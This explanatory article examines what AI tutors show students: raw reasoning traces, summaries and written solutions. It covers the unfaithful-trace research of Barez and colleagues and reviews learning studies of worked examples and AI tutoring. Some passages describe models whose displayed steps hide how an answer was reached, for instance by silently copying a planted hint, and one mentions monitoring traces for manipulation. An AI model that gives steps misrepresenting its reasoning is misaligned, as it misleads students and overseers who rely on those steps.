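# Showing an AI tutor's reasoning to students: learning, trust, and steps that may not match the answer

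## What an AI tutor shows a student, and what it means for steps to match an answer

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a student learn by exchanging messages in ordinary language. Current tutors run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on a very large body of writing. Some are made for schools and families, such as Khanmigo from the non-profit Khan Academy, but many students use a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. When a student asks for help with a mathematics or science problem, the tutor can give only the answer, or it can also show steps that appear to lead to it. Those steps may contain mistakes even when the answer is right. Even if every step is correct, the steps may misrepresent how the program reached the answer.

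A school arithmetic problem can show the difference. A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h. What is its average speed over the whole trip? The first leg takes 2 hours and the second takes 1 hour, so the car covers 120 km in 3 hours, and its average speed is 40 km/h. The tempting wrong answer is 45 km/h, the mean of the two speeds, which ignores that the car spends twice as long at the lower speed.

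### How a reasoning model writes before it answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model has to answer the car question immediately, it must produce "40" without first writing down the 2 hours and the 1 hour.

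A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Each line of the trace becomes input for the text that follows, so a "2 h" written early on is available when the model adds up the time. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese AI company's guide for developers, says the model writes the chain of thought before the final answer to make that answer more accurate. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a similar guide to the Claude models, describes a trace that restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail.

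Companies train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, a procedure that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, reports results on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. The two models also differ in their training, so this comparison alone does not show how much writing out the steps helped. But OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose as it spent longer on its chain of thought.

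The same token-by-token calculation produces both the trace and the answer, and the trace can help a model reach an answer without describing how the model got there. In Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), Alona Fyshe, a computer scientist and psychologist at the University of Alberta, points out that traces sound like something a tutor might say to a student, but warns that the words may not reflect the computation.

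### Trace, summary and written solution

For the car problem, a raw trace might read: "the mean of 30 and 60 is 45; no, the distances are equal, the times are not; 60/30 is 2, 60/60 is 1, so 3 hours; 120/3 is 40; check, 30 × 2 plus 60 × 1 is 120, good." This is rough working that still includes a false start, and nobody has edited it for a twelve-year-old.

Many products replace the trace with a trace summary, a shortened account of it. For this problem, the summary might be a single sentence: "Found the time for each leg, then divided total distance by total time." Anthropic says that with Claude, one model solves the problem and a different one writes the summary.

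The written solution is separate from both. It is the step-by-step explanation in the tutor's reply, addressed to the student. It might begin by defining average speed as total distance divided by total time, then go through the two legs with units. Anthropic's guide sets a summary and a reply side by side for a different problem, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Both contain the same arithmetic, but only the reply is written for a reader. The summary names Euclid's algorithm, gives three bare lines of division and ends at 21. The reply opens with a heading and a sentence explaining that the method is to divide repeatedly and take remainders.

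"Displayed steps" means whichever of these the student sees. Inaccuracies can enter each one differently. A trace may misdescribe the computation underneath it. A summary may also misdescribe the trace. In the thread *Massive Regression* on Google's developer forum, one user complained that Gemini's summaries were often plainly wrong about the reasoning they condensed, though this is one person's impression, not a measurement. A written solution is a new text, not meant as a record, and the model may compose it along quite different lines from the trace.

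Sometimes there is no trace to show. On its current models, Anthropic lets Claude decide whether a request needs one, and simple requests may get none. The car problem could well be one of these, as could much school homework.

### What products have shown, and what they show now

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the raw trace from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the trace, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating the user. That meant it could not train the trace to follow company policy or user preferences, and it did not want to show the public such unpolished text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. The company acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and it tried to make up for some of them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in the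 answer.

DeepSeek made the opposite choice. On 20 January 2025 it released its R1 model for anyone to download and put it on a public chat site, where users could read the chain of thought as it appeared (DeepSeek, 2025). Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* suggested that this display might influence other companies as much as anything else DeepSeek had done, and for a short while that seemed right. In February 2025 Anthropic made the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible as a research preview. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), argued that a visible trace makes answers easier to understand and check, but cautioned that the trace would contain wrong and half-formed ideas and that the company did not know whether it truly represented what went on in the model.

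AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text of its reasoning, while the next generation, Claude 4, returned summaries. Summaries are now usual at the large American companies. Anthropic offers developers a summary or nothing, never the raw trace, and its newer models return nothing by default. Requests to reproduce the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar system, in which the model generates full "thoughts" and developers can ask for summaries of them. DeepSeek still returns the whole chain of thought in a field next to the answer.

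Any developer who runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models can see their raw reasoning traces, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to show end users a summary instead, as ChatGPT does. One reason it gives is that a raw trace can reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. In a tutor, those instructions may include the answer key, which is the correct answer or reference solution given to the tutor in advance and not shown to the student.

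So a company can show students the raw trace if it builds its tutor on DeepSeek, but not if it builds on Claude or Gemini.

Study modes change a different part of the screen, the reply. OpenAI introduced one for ChatGPT, promising step-by-step guidance instead of quick answers. Its help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, lists what the mode can do: ask what the student already knows or would try next, explain an idea simply and then in more detail, and check understanding with questions. The mode works with every ChatGPT model, but OpenAI says it can make mistakes and will sometimes give a direct answer anyway. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, a student already knows that the answer is B and wants help reasoning towards it. Products made for learners differ just as widely in what they put in the reply. AI Central's *The summer of the AI tutor* (2026) contrasts Khanmigo, which answers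 a confused student with a question, with Photomath, which returns a full solution from a photograph of the problem.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since 7 October 2026 GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin its answer while it is still reasoning and add to the answer later. Reasoning that happens after a sentence of the answer is written cannot have produced that sentence.

### Four things that "matching the answer" can mean

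Suppose a tutor gives the correct answer to the car problem, 40 km/h. The table gives four sets of steps a student might see above that answer, and where the 40 came from in each case.

| Steps the student reads | Source of the 40 | Valid? | Lead to 40? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30 = 2 h; 60/60 = 1 h; 120 km / 3 h = 40 km/h | These steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60/30 = 2 h; 60/60 = 1 h; 120 km / 3 h = 40 km/h | An answer key | Yes | Yes | No |
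| "The mean is 45, but the slow half lasts longer, so take off 5" | These steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The mean of 30 and 60 is 45, so the average speed is 45" | Something the steps leave out | No | No | No |

**Validity.** A valid step is correct and follows from earlier steps, regardless of how the model produced it. Most of the "take off 5" solution in the table is valid. The mean of 30 and 60 is 45, and the car spends longer on the slow half, so its true average must be below 45. Subtracting 5 gives the right answer, but nothing in the solution justifies that number. If the car drove the first leg at 20 km/h, the same method would give 40 − 5 = 35, but the car would take 3 hours and then 1 hour to cover its 120 km, averaging 30. For two equal distances at speeds *a* and *b*, the average is below the mean by (*a* − *b*)²/[2(*a* + *b*)], which is 5 for speeds of 30 and 60 and 10 for speeds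 of 20 and 60. A solution that derived this formula and then subtracted 5 would be valid.

**Leading to the answer.** Steps can contradict the answer printed below them, as when the working ends at 45 and the answer line gives 40. A mismatch can also occur in the middle of a solution. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It wrongly computes the third side as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct 13 without comment and gets the right perimeter, 30. A student who followed the written steps literally would get 33. The model corrected the 16 to 13 outside the text, so a mismatch like this is also a sign that the steps don't fully explain how it reached the answer.

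**Faithful** steps accurately represent the process that produced the answer, whether or not they are valid. Barez and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an explanation must be procedurally correct and also reflect the model's decision process. That suits their question of when people in fields such as medicine and law may rely on a trace, but for tutoring it groups together two faults that need different remedies. Their definition makes both the solution written from the answer key and the "take off 5" solution unfaithful, although the first is sound mathematics that misrepresents how the answer was produced and the second accurately records a bad method.

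Their paper also supplies a way to think about what it takes for a step to matter. If one can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step did no work. Change "2 hours" to "3 hours" in the trace for the car problem, and a model whose answer depends on that line should go on to a total of 4 hours and an average of 30. If it still gives 40, the line was decoration. An outside influence can be missing from the steps as well. In another of their examples, a prompt about the triangle contains the false hint that the three sides add up to 32, and a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. (Tests with planted hints find such omissions often.)

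Faithfulness comes in degrees, since no sentence describes all the numerical calculation inside a model. Barez and colleagues cite work that found Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by calculating and partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. They do not require a trace to match these processes one-to-one. A trace can leave much out and still give a reader enough information to understand or predict what the model will do.

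The table has no column for **suiting the learner**, because that depends on who is reading. The line 2/(1/30 + 1/60) = 40 is valid, leads to the answer, and could also be a faithful record, but it is of little use to a pupil who has never met the harmonic mean. The raw trace with its false start at 45 might show one student how to catch a common mistake, while another might stop reading at 45. A student who is close to solving the problem may need only the question "How long does each leg take?" rather than a solution.

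Some of these faults are also easier for a student to notice than others. Anyone who reads to the end can see a 45 above a 40. A student needs some grasp of average speed to see what is wrong with taking off 5, and average speed is what the student came to learn. Nobody can tell the first two rows of the table apart by reading them, since the words are identical. This hardly matters to a student who only wants to know why 40 is right, because the proof is equally good in both. But it matters to a student or teacher who takes the fluent working as evidence that the tutor can solve such problems unaided, and who will trust it on the next problem, where the key may be missing or contain a misprint.

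### Three positions, and the facts that divide them

People can take three broad positions on what an AI tutor should show students. The first is that the tutor should show the steps. The second is that students should try the problem before seeing any steps. The third is that the tutor should hide its raw reasoning and show a separate explanation written for the learner. These positions can be combined, since a tutor could require an attempt first and then show a written solution.

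They disagree on four questions of fact. The first is how often the displayed steps misrepresent how the tutor produced the answer. The second is how often a right answer comes with invalid steps. The third is how wrong steps affect students' learning gain, meaning their improvement on a test taken without the tutor, not their performance while it is helping. The fourth is how visible reasoning affects trust and calibration, which is how closely a student's confidence, in the tutor or in their own work, matches actual accuracy.

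## The case for showing the steps

Long before language models existed, psychologists found in experiments that beginners learned more from reading solutions than from working problems out alone. Those experiments are the main support for showing a student the steps to an answer such as 40 km/h, not just the answer. Advocates of showing the steps also argue that students learn by explaining steps to themselves, that experts' reasoning is usually hidden, and that a bare answer gives a student little to check.

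### Worked examples and working memory

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution for a learner to study. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) includes a typical one. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two without putting the first back. What is the chance of drawing red and then white? The solution starts with the chance of red on the first draw, which is 3/5. Four balls then remain and two of them are white, so the chance of white on the second draw is 2/4. Multiplying the two gives 3/10.

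*The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) reports five experiments on an alternative to learning by solving many problems, the approach many educators favored for much of the twentieth century. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. In the other four experiments, some students studied a solution and then solved a similar problem, while others only solved problems. Students got through the examples much faster than the problems. Afterwards, those who had studied examples also solved new problems of the same structure faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which held study time constant, they needed about half as long on similar test problems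 and made about a fifth as many errors, according to notes by Andy Matuschak, who designs and studies tools for learning.

The advantage disappeared when the test problems had a different structure. Sweller and Cooper concluded that students may need considerable practice and a wider range of problems before they can extract a general rule. So even the founding experiment does not support showing a student one solution and expecting her to solve different kinds of problems.

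The usual explanation concerns working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. Suppose a student has to make *x* the subject of *ax* = *bx* + *c* and has never seen such a problem. She might divide by *a*, which gives *x* = (*bx* + *c*)/*a* and leaves *x* on both sides. She might divide by *x* and get *a* = *b* + *c*/*x*, which looks worse. At each step she looks for a move that brings the equation closer to the form she wants, a strategy called means-ends analysis. Meanwhile she must remember the goal, the current equation and the moves that failed. According to cognitive load theory, as Likourezos and Kalyuga describe it, this burden makes ordinary problem solving an inefficient way for beginners to learn. The student may reach the answer but remember almost nothing about how she did it.

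A worked example shows the student how to solve a problem, so she doesn't have to search for a solution herself. She reads *ax* − *bx* = *c*, then *x*(*a* − *b*) = *c*, then *x* = *c*/(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* differ, and can focus on why it helps to gather the *x* terms first. She should come away with a schema, a pattern in long-term memory that lets her recognise this kind of problem and recall the method for it.

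A worked example has to be valid and easy to follow, but it doesn't have to show how the tutor actually reached the answer. A student would learn the same algebra from three lines of working if the tutor had written them from an answer key.

The layout of worked examples affects whether they help students learn. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller in which students learned circle geometry from worked examples that separated the explanation from the diagram. The examples gave no advantage, and students who had only solved problems were quicker on the test. When the experimenters moved the explanations into the diagram, the examples helped again. Ward and Sweller later found the same pattern in the homework of high-school physics students. A chat tutor that prints text beneath a student's photograph of a triangle uses much the same layout that failed. A raw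 reasoning trace, which includes abandoned attempts, is even less like the examples in these experiments.

### Explaining the steps to oneself

In a 1989 study of how students learn to solve problems from examples, Michelene Chi and colleagues found that the students who learned more explained the steps to themselves as they read. Such a student, reading the line 60/60 = 1 h in a solution to an average-speed problem, might ask why one divides distance by speed, and why the shorter time should count for less in the average. If she saw only the answer, 40 km/h, she would have no steps to explain.

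Self-explanation takes time, though, and some students explain badly. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning* (Eason Chen, 2026) tested whether a language model could help with poor explanations. The 92 adults, recruited online, knew algebra but not advanced calculus, and each did an hour of calculus practice. One group only solved problems, another chose explanations from a menu, and a third wrote explanations in their own words. A language model graded the written explanations and supplied a correction after two poor attempts in a row.

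The people who wrote explanations finished about 17 problems in the hour, compared with 59 for those who only practised, yet both groups improved by about 9% overall. The writers scored 11.9 percentage points higher on questions about whether a problem contained enough information to solve. Choosing from a menu made no detectable difference. Chen found the advantage only on this type of question, in a single session outside a classroom, and could not separate the effect of writing from the effect of the corrections. The results suggest that a tutor helps students more by having them explain steps than by giving them a finished explanation to read.

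### Making an expert's thinking visible

An apprentice tailor can watch the master cut the cloth, but a pupil watching a mathematician write out a solution can't see how the mathematician chooses between methods. Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman argued in 1989 that teachers should make this thinking visible, an approach they called cognitive apprenticeship. The expert thinks aloud while solving a problem, including any doubts and corrections. The pupil then tries similar problems with coaching, and the expert gives less help as the pupil improves. One of their examples was reciprocal teaching, in which a teacher and pupils take turns leading the discussion of a text. Atkinson and colleagues cite reciprocal teaching as a method that began in controlled research and later succeeded widely in classrooms.

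The apprenticeship argument supports showing the raw trace more strongly than the other arguments for showing steps do. A polished solution to the car problem leaves out the false start at 45, which a pupil would hear from an expert thinking aloud. But an apprentice learns from the master's actual decisions, so the comparison holds only if the trace records how the model reached 40. A worked example doesn't have to meet that condition. A trace that fails to meet it may still be useful, because a teacher who pretends to fall for 45 and then catches the mistake teaches the same check as one who really fell for it. However, a staged mistake cannot teach the student how the tutor itself works or how far to trust it.

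### What a student can check

Suppose a student gets 40 km/h and the tutor replies "45 km/h". She learns only that one of them is wrong. If the tutor adds that 45 is the mean of 30 and 60, she can see where the two solutions differ and ask whether averaging the speeds is allowed.

A student can sometimes check an answer without seeing any steps. She can test *x* = 5 as a solution of 3*x* + 4 = 19 by putting it back into the equation. But a failed check doesn't show her where the mistake is, and many school problems can't be checked this way. Steps break one hard judgement into several easier ones. The benefit depends on whether students make those judgements, and in another of Chen's experiments, written reasoning made people more willing to accept an AI's wrong advice.

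### Step-by-step tutoring software

Software that follows each line of a student's work is decades older than ChatGPT. The best-known family is the Cognitive Tutor, whose algebra version gives feedback on errors and offers hints about the next step. The evidence that these hints improve learning is weaker than their popularity suggests. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) describes a 1995 experiment that randomly assigned students to versions of the tutor with different kinds of feedback. Students who could ask for hints finished sooner than those who could not, but the researchers detected no effect on how much they learned.

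Critics of the worked-example research also noted that the comparison group in the early experiments had no help, so examples might only beat unaided practice. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments that compared a standard Cognitive Tutor with a version that included worked examples. In the first, students with examples reached about the same skill and understanding in less time, and the second found the time saving again. Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2012) alternated worked examples with Cognitive Tutor problems for algebra students, while a control group solved everything on the tutor. The control group needed more time on the material that the others read as examples, but it made fewer errors and asked for fewer hints on the practice problems that followed.

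Compared with a good step-by-step tutor, full solutions save time. Sweller and Cooper could make a larger claim when comparing full solutions with unaided practice, and that comparison is still the relevant one for a student whose realistic alternative is a textbook and no help.

### Solutions written by language models

Three experiments compare a language model's explanations with bare answers. The two earlier experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, which made many more mistakes in school mathematics than current models do.

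*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people practised high-school-level maths problems and then took a test on similar ones without help. About 1,200 people took part, recruited through an Amazon platform for paid online tasks, according to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*. Some had to try each practice problem before seeing the answer, while others saw the answer first. Some saw only the answer, and the rest also saw an explanation from either ordinary GPT-4 or GPT-4 instructed to act like a human tutor. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, showed in a talk how these explanations could differ, according to Kumar and colleagues' page at Microsoft. On one problem, ordinary GPT-4 gave a correct but obscure formula to memorise, while the instructed version suggested picking a convenient value for an unspecified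 number and working from there.

People who saw explanations did better on the test than people who saw only answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first. People also tended to adopt the strategies in the explanations they saw, which is some evidence that they learned from the steps. The differences look modest for people who saw the answer before trying the problem. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models in academic fields, gives their approximate test scores as 50–52% with answers only, 50–55% with ordinary explanations and 55–60% with tutor-like explanations.

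In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) compared ChatGPT's solutions with help written by people. They analysed 274 adults from the same kind of online platform, each assigned to one of three algebra topics or to statistics. Everyone answered three questions, practised on five problems and answered the same three questions again. During practice, one group could open a worked solution by ChatGPT 3.5. Another could open hints written by undergraduates with tutoring experience, and some hints broke the problem into smaller questions. A control group was told whether each answer was right and could ask for the correct one, but saw no steps.

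Scores rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT's solutions, 11.6 with the human hints and 1.9 with answers alone. The only statistically significant difference was between ChatGPT's solutions and answers alone. The overall averages somewhat overstate ChatGPT's advantage because, by chance, more of its group was assigned college algebra, the topic with the lowest starting scores. As a result, the ChatGPT group began at 44% and the control group at 55%. But the ChatGPT group also gained most within each of the four topics, so the mix of topics cannot explain the whole result.

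An earlier pilot by the same researchers had suggested the opposite. In *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023), a study of 77 adults, those given human hints gained more than those given ChatGPT's in both topics tested. In intermediate algebra, though, the ChatGPT group scored 80% before any practice, compared with 51% for the other group, so it had little room to improve. The pilot also compared complete solutions from ChatGPT with human hints that often asked the learner to do something, so its results can't show whether the author or the format made the difference.

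Both experiments used only solutions that had passed a check. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT gave wrong steps and a wrong answer on 32% of the problems, and Pardos and Bhandari discarded those problems before anyone saw them. Their 17-point result therefore measures the value of correct steps. A student using ChatGPT 3.5 at home had nobody to remove the incorrect solutions.

### A newer result that points the other way

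Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, present a serious recent challenge to the idea that explaining steps beats showing an answer. They recruited 400 American adults who had failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each then worked on three harder problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing surrounds a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, and the correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

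After each attempt, one group saw the correct equation. A second group also saw a prepared explanation with a diagram. A third saw both, plus two or three sentences from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about their error if they had made one. The fourth group worked through a series of smaller questions from the same model in a chat until they corrected the equation or used up six replies. The researchers had given this chat tutor the answer and the explanation in advance. Learners took a test without help immediately afterward.

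| Feedback after each attempt | Test score, skills practised | Test score, combined skills | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Prepared explanation | 48% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Prepared explanation plus comment on the error | 42% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Guided questions | 54% | 42% | 13.3 |

Guided questions beat the two kinds of explanation by 9 percentage points on the skills people had practised, or 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). The result only just passed the usual statistical threshold (*p* = 0.048), and the questions took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the questions would bring no benefit, which makes bias towards this result less likely. They had also predicted that explanations would beat the correct equation alone, but found no reliable difference. Adding a comment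 on the learner's own error to the general explanation brought no measurable benefit. People still rated explanations as more helpful than bare answers.

This result fits poorly with the worked-example research, because the participants were beginners, whom full solutions are supposed to help most. Asher and colleagues call it surprising. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, in which detailed feedback usually worked better than correct answers alone, and suggest that their participants may have known too little to understand an explanation.

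The task may also matter. An equation such as 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500 shows much of the reasoning behind it, since a learner who left out the gate can see the missing −10, whereas an answer like "40 km/h" shows none. "Answer only" therefore gave learners more information here than it would for many homework problems. Learners who got guided questions also saw the steps, because the questions took them through the problem one part at a time and the tutor explained the equation at the end. The experiment is evidence against giving a finished explanation as the only help, but we can conclude much less from it about whether students should see steps at some point.

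### When full solutions stop helping

A worked solution that frees a beginner's working memory can waste a more skilled student's time. A student who already knows how to solve average-speed problems must still read each line, match it to what she knows and work out whether the tutor means something different. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. As learners gain skill, the advantage of worked examples over problem solving shrinks and can turn into a disadvantage. *Effects of Worked Example on Students' Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems* reports a full reversal among high-ability students, while low-ability students benefited more from the examples.

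Lin Ler's *Balancing the Equation* describes a milder form of this pattern. In a study of 661 high-school physics students, weaker students gained most from richer AI feedback. The benefit shrank for stronger students, but Ler does not report that the feedback harmed them. Atkinson and colleagues give a reason to expect the benefit to change as students gain skill. In the theory they adopt, learners first copy the pattern of a known example and then form rules they can put into words. Performance becomes quick and automatic only through long practice, and reading more solutions is a poor substitute for that practice.

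Defenders of worked examples reply that the tutor should remove steps gradually, which they call fading. For the car problem, the tutor would first show the whole solution. It might then change the first speed to 20 km/h, give the times of 3 hours and 1 hour, and leave the student to find the average speed, 30 km/h. Next, it might change the first speed to 40 km/h and give only the time for the first leg, 1.5 hours, leaving the student to find the second time and the average speed, 48 km/h. After that, the student would get a problem with no steps. *The worked-example effect* used faded examples like these, so its time savings are evidence for fading as well as for examples, although neither experiment compared fading with full solutions throughout.

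Fading works only if the tutor can estimate what the student can do. Cognitive Tutors do this with knowledge tracing, which *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving* describes as a constantly updated model of the student's knowledge. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a student has mastered a skill, that a student with the skill still slips 10% of the time, and that one without it guesses correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the estimate of mastery rises to (0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 75%. After a wrong answer, it drops to about 8%. The software then raises the estimate slightly to account for what the student may have learned from the attempt. A high estimate is a signal to remove steps.

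A general chatbot that receives one pasted homework problem has no such history. OpenAI's study mode can ask what the student already knows, but it then has to rely on the student's own estimate, and a student who only wants something to copy can claim to know nothing.

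## The case for making students try before they see the steps

A student with a chatbot can get a full solution to the car problem before she has thought about it. If she copies 40 km/h into her homework, it looks just like the homework of a classmate who worked out the two times herself. The argument for holding steps back starts from the difference between doing well with help and learning. A student who has to recall what average speed means, or notice that 45 ignores the extra time spent on the slow leg, is doing the work that she will later remember. A tutor that supplies steps on demand does that work for her. A tutor should instead ask for an attempt, give the smallest hint that gets her moving again, and release the full solution late or not at all. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of published studies, takes the similar view that reasoning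 can suffer when students use AI to bypass the struggle of acquiring a skill.

Advocates of trying first can accept the findings of worked-example research, which seem to contradict them, because they think struggle is useful only if help arrives before the student gives up or starts guessing. An attempt also gives the tutor something to respond to, since nobody knows that the student averages speeds until she writes 45. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, explanations helped most when people had already tried the problem. That result supports showing the steps after an attempt, but not the stronger proposal that a tutor should replace the steps with questions. Most experiments on AI tutors don't separate the two proposals.

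### How a tutor holds back the steps

The easiest way to make students try first is to instruct the model to ask for their work. Developers can put this instruction in a system prompt, which is text placed before everything the student types that the model takes into account in each reply. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the prompt for a tutor they tested in a Turkish high school. It instructs the model to ask for the student's work before helping, to give as little information as possible at first and more if the student is still stuck, and never to give the full solution. In one problem, students must find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The prompt for that problem includes the answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, the solution steps and a list of likely mistakes. A student who says the slope is 2 has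 read off the coefficient of *x* without first rearranging the equation to *y* = (2/3)*x* + 5/3, and the model should point that out.

An instruction like this makes the tutor unlikely to give a full solution, but a student can still work around it. If the tutor gives more help whenever she is stuck, she can type "idk" until the hints add up to a solution.

Developers can also build the restriction into the software. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes NUMI, a maths practice site with an AI tutor beside each problem. A student who clicks "Help me get started" gets a choice between two first steps, one correct and one based on a common misconception. For the car problem, she might choose between averaging the two speeds and finding the time for each leg. The button then disappears until she has attempted two more questions. The software also uses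 further prompts to check each draft reply for mistakes and rewrite weak ones before she sees them.

In the strictest design, students can't chat with the tutor. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, built such a tool for university students learning to write mathematical proofs. The student pastes in her own attempt, and the tool highlights faulty passages and comments on them. She can't ask it for a proof because it has nowhere to type a question.

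### The experiment in Turkish classrooms

The best-known evidence for holding steps back comes from Bastani and colleagues' test of their tutor at a high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, from about 50 classes, attended four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

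Only the practice period differed between classes. One group had their notes and textbook. Another also had GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its prompt included the problem and told the model to tutor the student and follow her instructions carefully. It would usually give a solution if asked. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with the restrictive prompt described above. The school assigned ordinary students to classes at random, and the researchers then assigned whole classes to the three conditions.

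The table shows average scores out of 100. Each AI group's score is the textbook group's average plus the difference Bastani and colleagues estimated for that AI group after adjusting for earlier grades and other factors.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had never had AI, a loss of about five points out of 100. The restricted GPT Tutor avoided this harm, but its students did only about as well as the textbook group despite their very large advantage in practice. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

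Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower scores to copying. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, and only a small share of its conversations contained no such request or bare repetition of the question. With GPT Tutor, students increasingly offered attempts and asked for help as the sessions went on. Students did not do detectably worse on exam problems when GPT Base had made more reasoning errors on the matching practice problems. This is evidence against the other possible explanation, that wrong solutions misled students, even though GPT Base was right only about half the time. Its arithmetic errors also lowered students' practice scores about as much as its errors of method, although high-school students should be able to catch arithmetic errors if they read the working.

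The experiment can't show that withholding the solution protected the GPT Tutor group. GPT Tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes, so the researchers changed accuracy and withholding together. To separate the two effects, they would have needed another chatbot that had the correct solution and gave it to anyone who asked. Pardos and Bhandari's online experiment comes fairly close to this comparison, and its checked ChatGPT solutions helped adults learn. But those adults had little reason to copy, while in Turkey practice scores counted towards students' final grades.

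The result shows what happens when teenagers can get an answer just by asking and a mark depends on it. It also doesn't count against giving students solutions to study. The narrower title of the paper's 2025 journal version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, allows for this.

### Full solutions against guided steps

The NUMI experiment, run by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Wharton School, comes closer to the question of what to show. In March 2026 nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used the site for one class period of about 50 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each student to have the AI tutor or not. Most students took a four-question test a week later, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not.

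The students without AI watched the same video and worked on the same problems as the others. Whenever one of them submitted a wrong answer, NUMI showed her the full worked solution to review before she continued.

The AI group could see worked solutions too. After a student's first mistake, the tutor named the likely misconception and took her through the solution one step at a time, with a question at each step and the option to skip. After later mistakes, it alternated between this walkthrough and the ordinary solution, where she could select any step to get an explanation of the idea behind it. She could also ask for the two-option hint before answering. So both groups normally made an attempt and then saw how to solve the problem, but they differed in whether anything made them think about each line. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* points out that a student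 can skim a finished solution and move on.

The results depended on a second random assignment. Half the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on, which Oreopoulos and colleagues call the mastery condition. The other half could move on more freely, and for them the AI tutor made no detectable difference to the later test. The table gives the results under the mastery condition for the first exercise, which nearly everyone reached.

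| Students under the mastery rule | Worked solution only | With AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Next attempt correct after a mistake | 32% | 40% |
| Further attempts until a correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until a correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Correct a week later, practised topic | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| Correct a week later, unpractised topic | 33.9% | 34.1% |

The gain of about 3 percentage points on the practised topic is just short of statistical significance at the usual level (*p* = 0.065), and it is based on one question per student. It is comparable to the benefit of practice itself, which was 4.3 points on the same exercise for students with neither the AI tutor nor the mastery rule. Oreopoulos and colleagues report a larger gain, about 6 points, on the topics they class as more difficult. But students without AI scored 44% on those topics and only 30% on the "easier" ones, so it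 is unclear what the label means.

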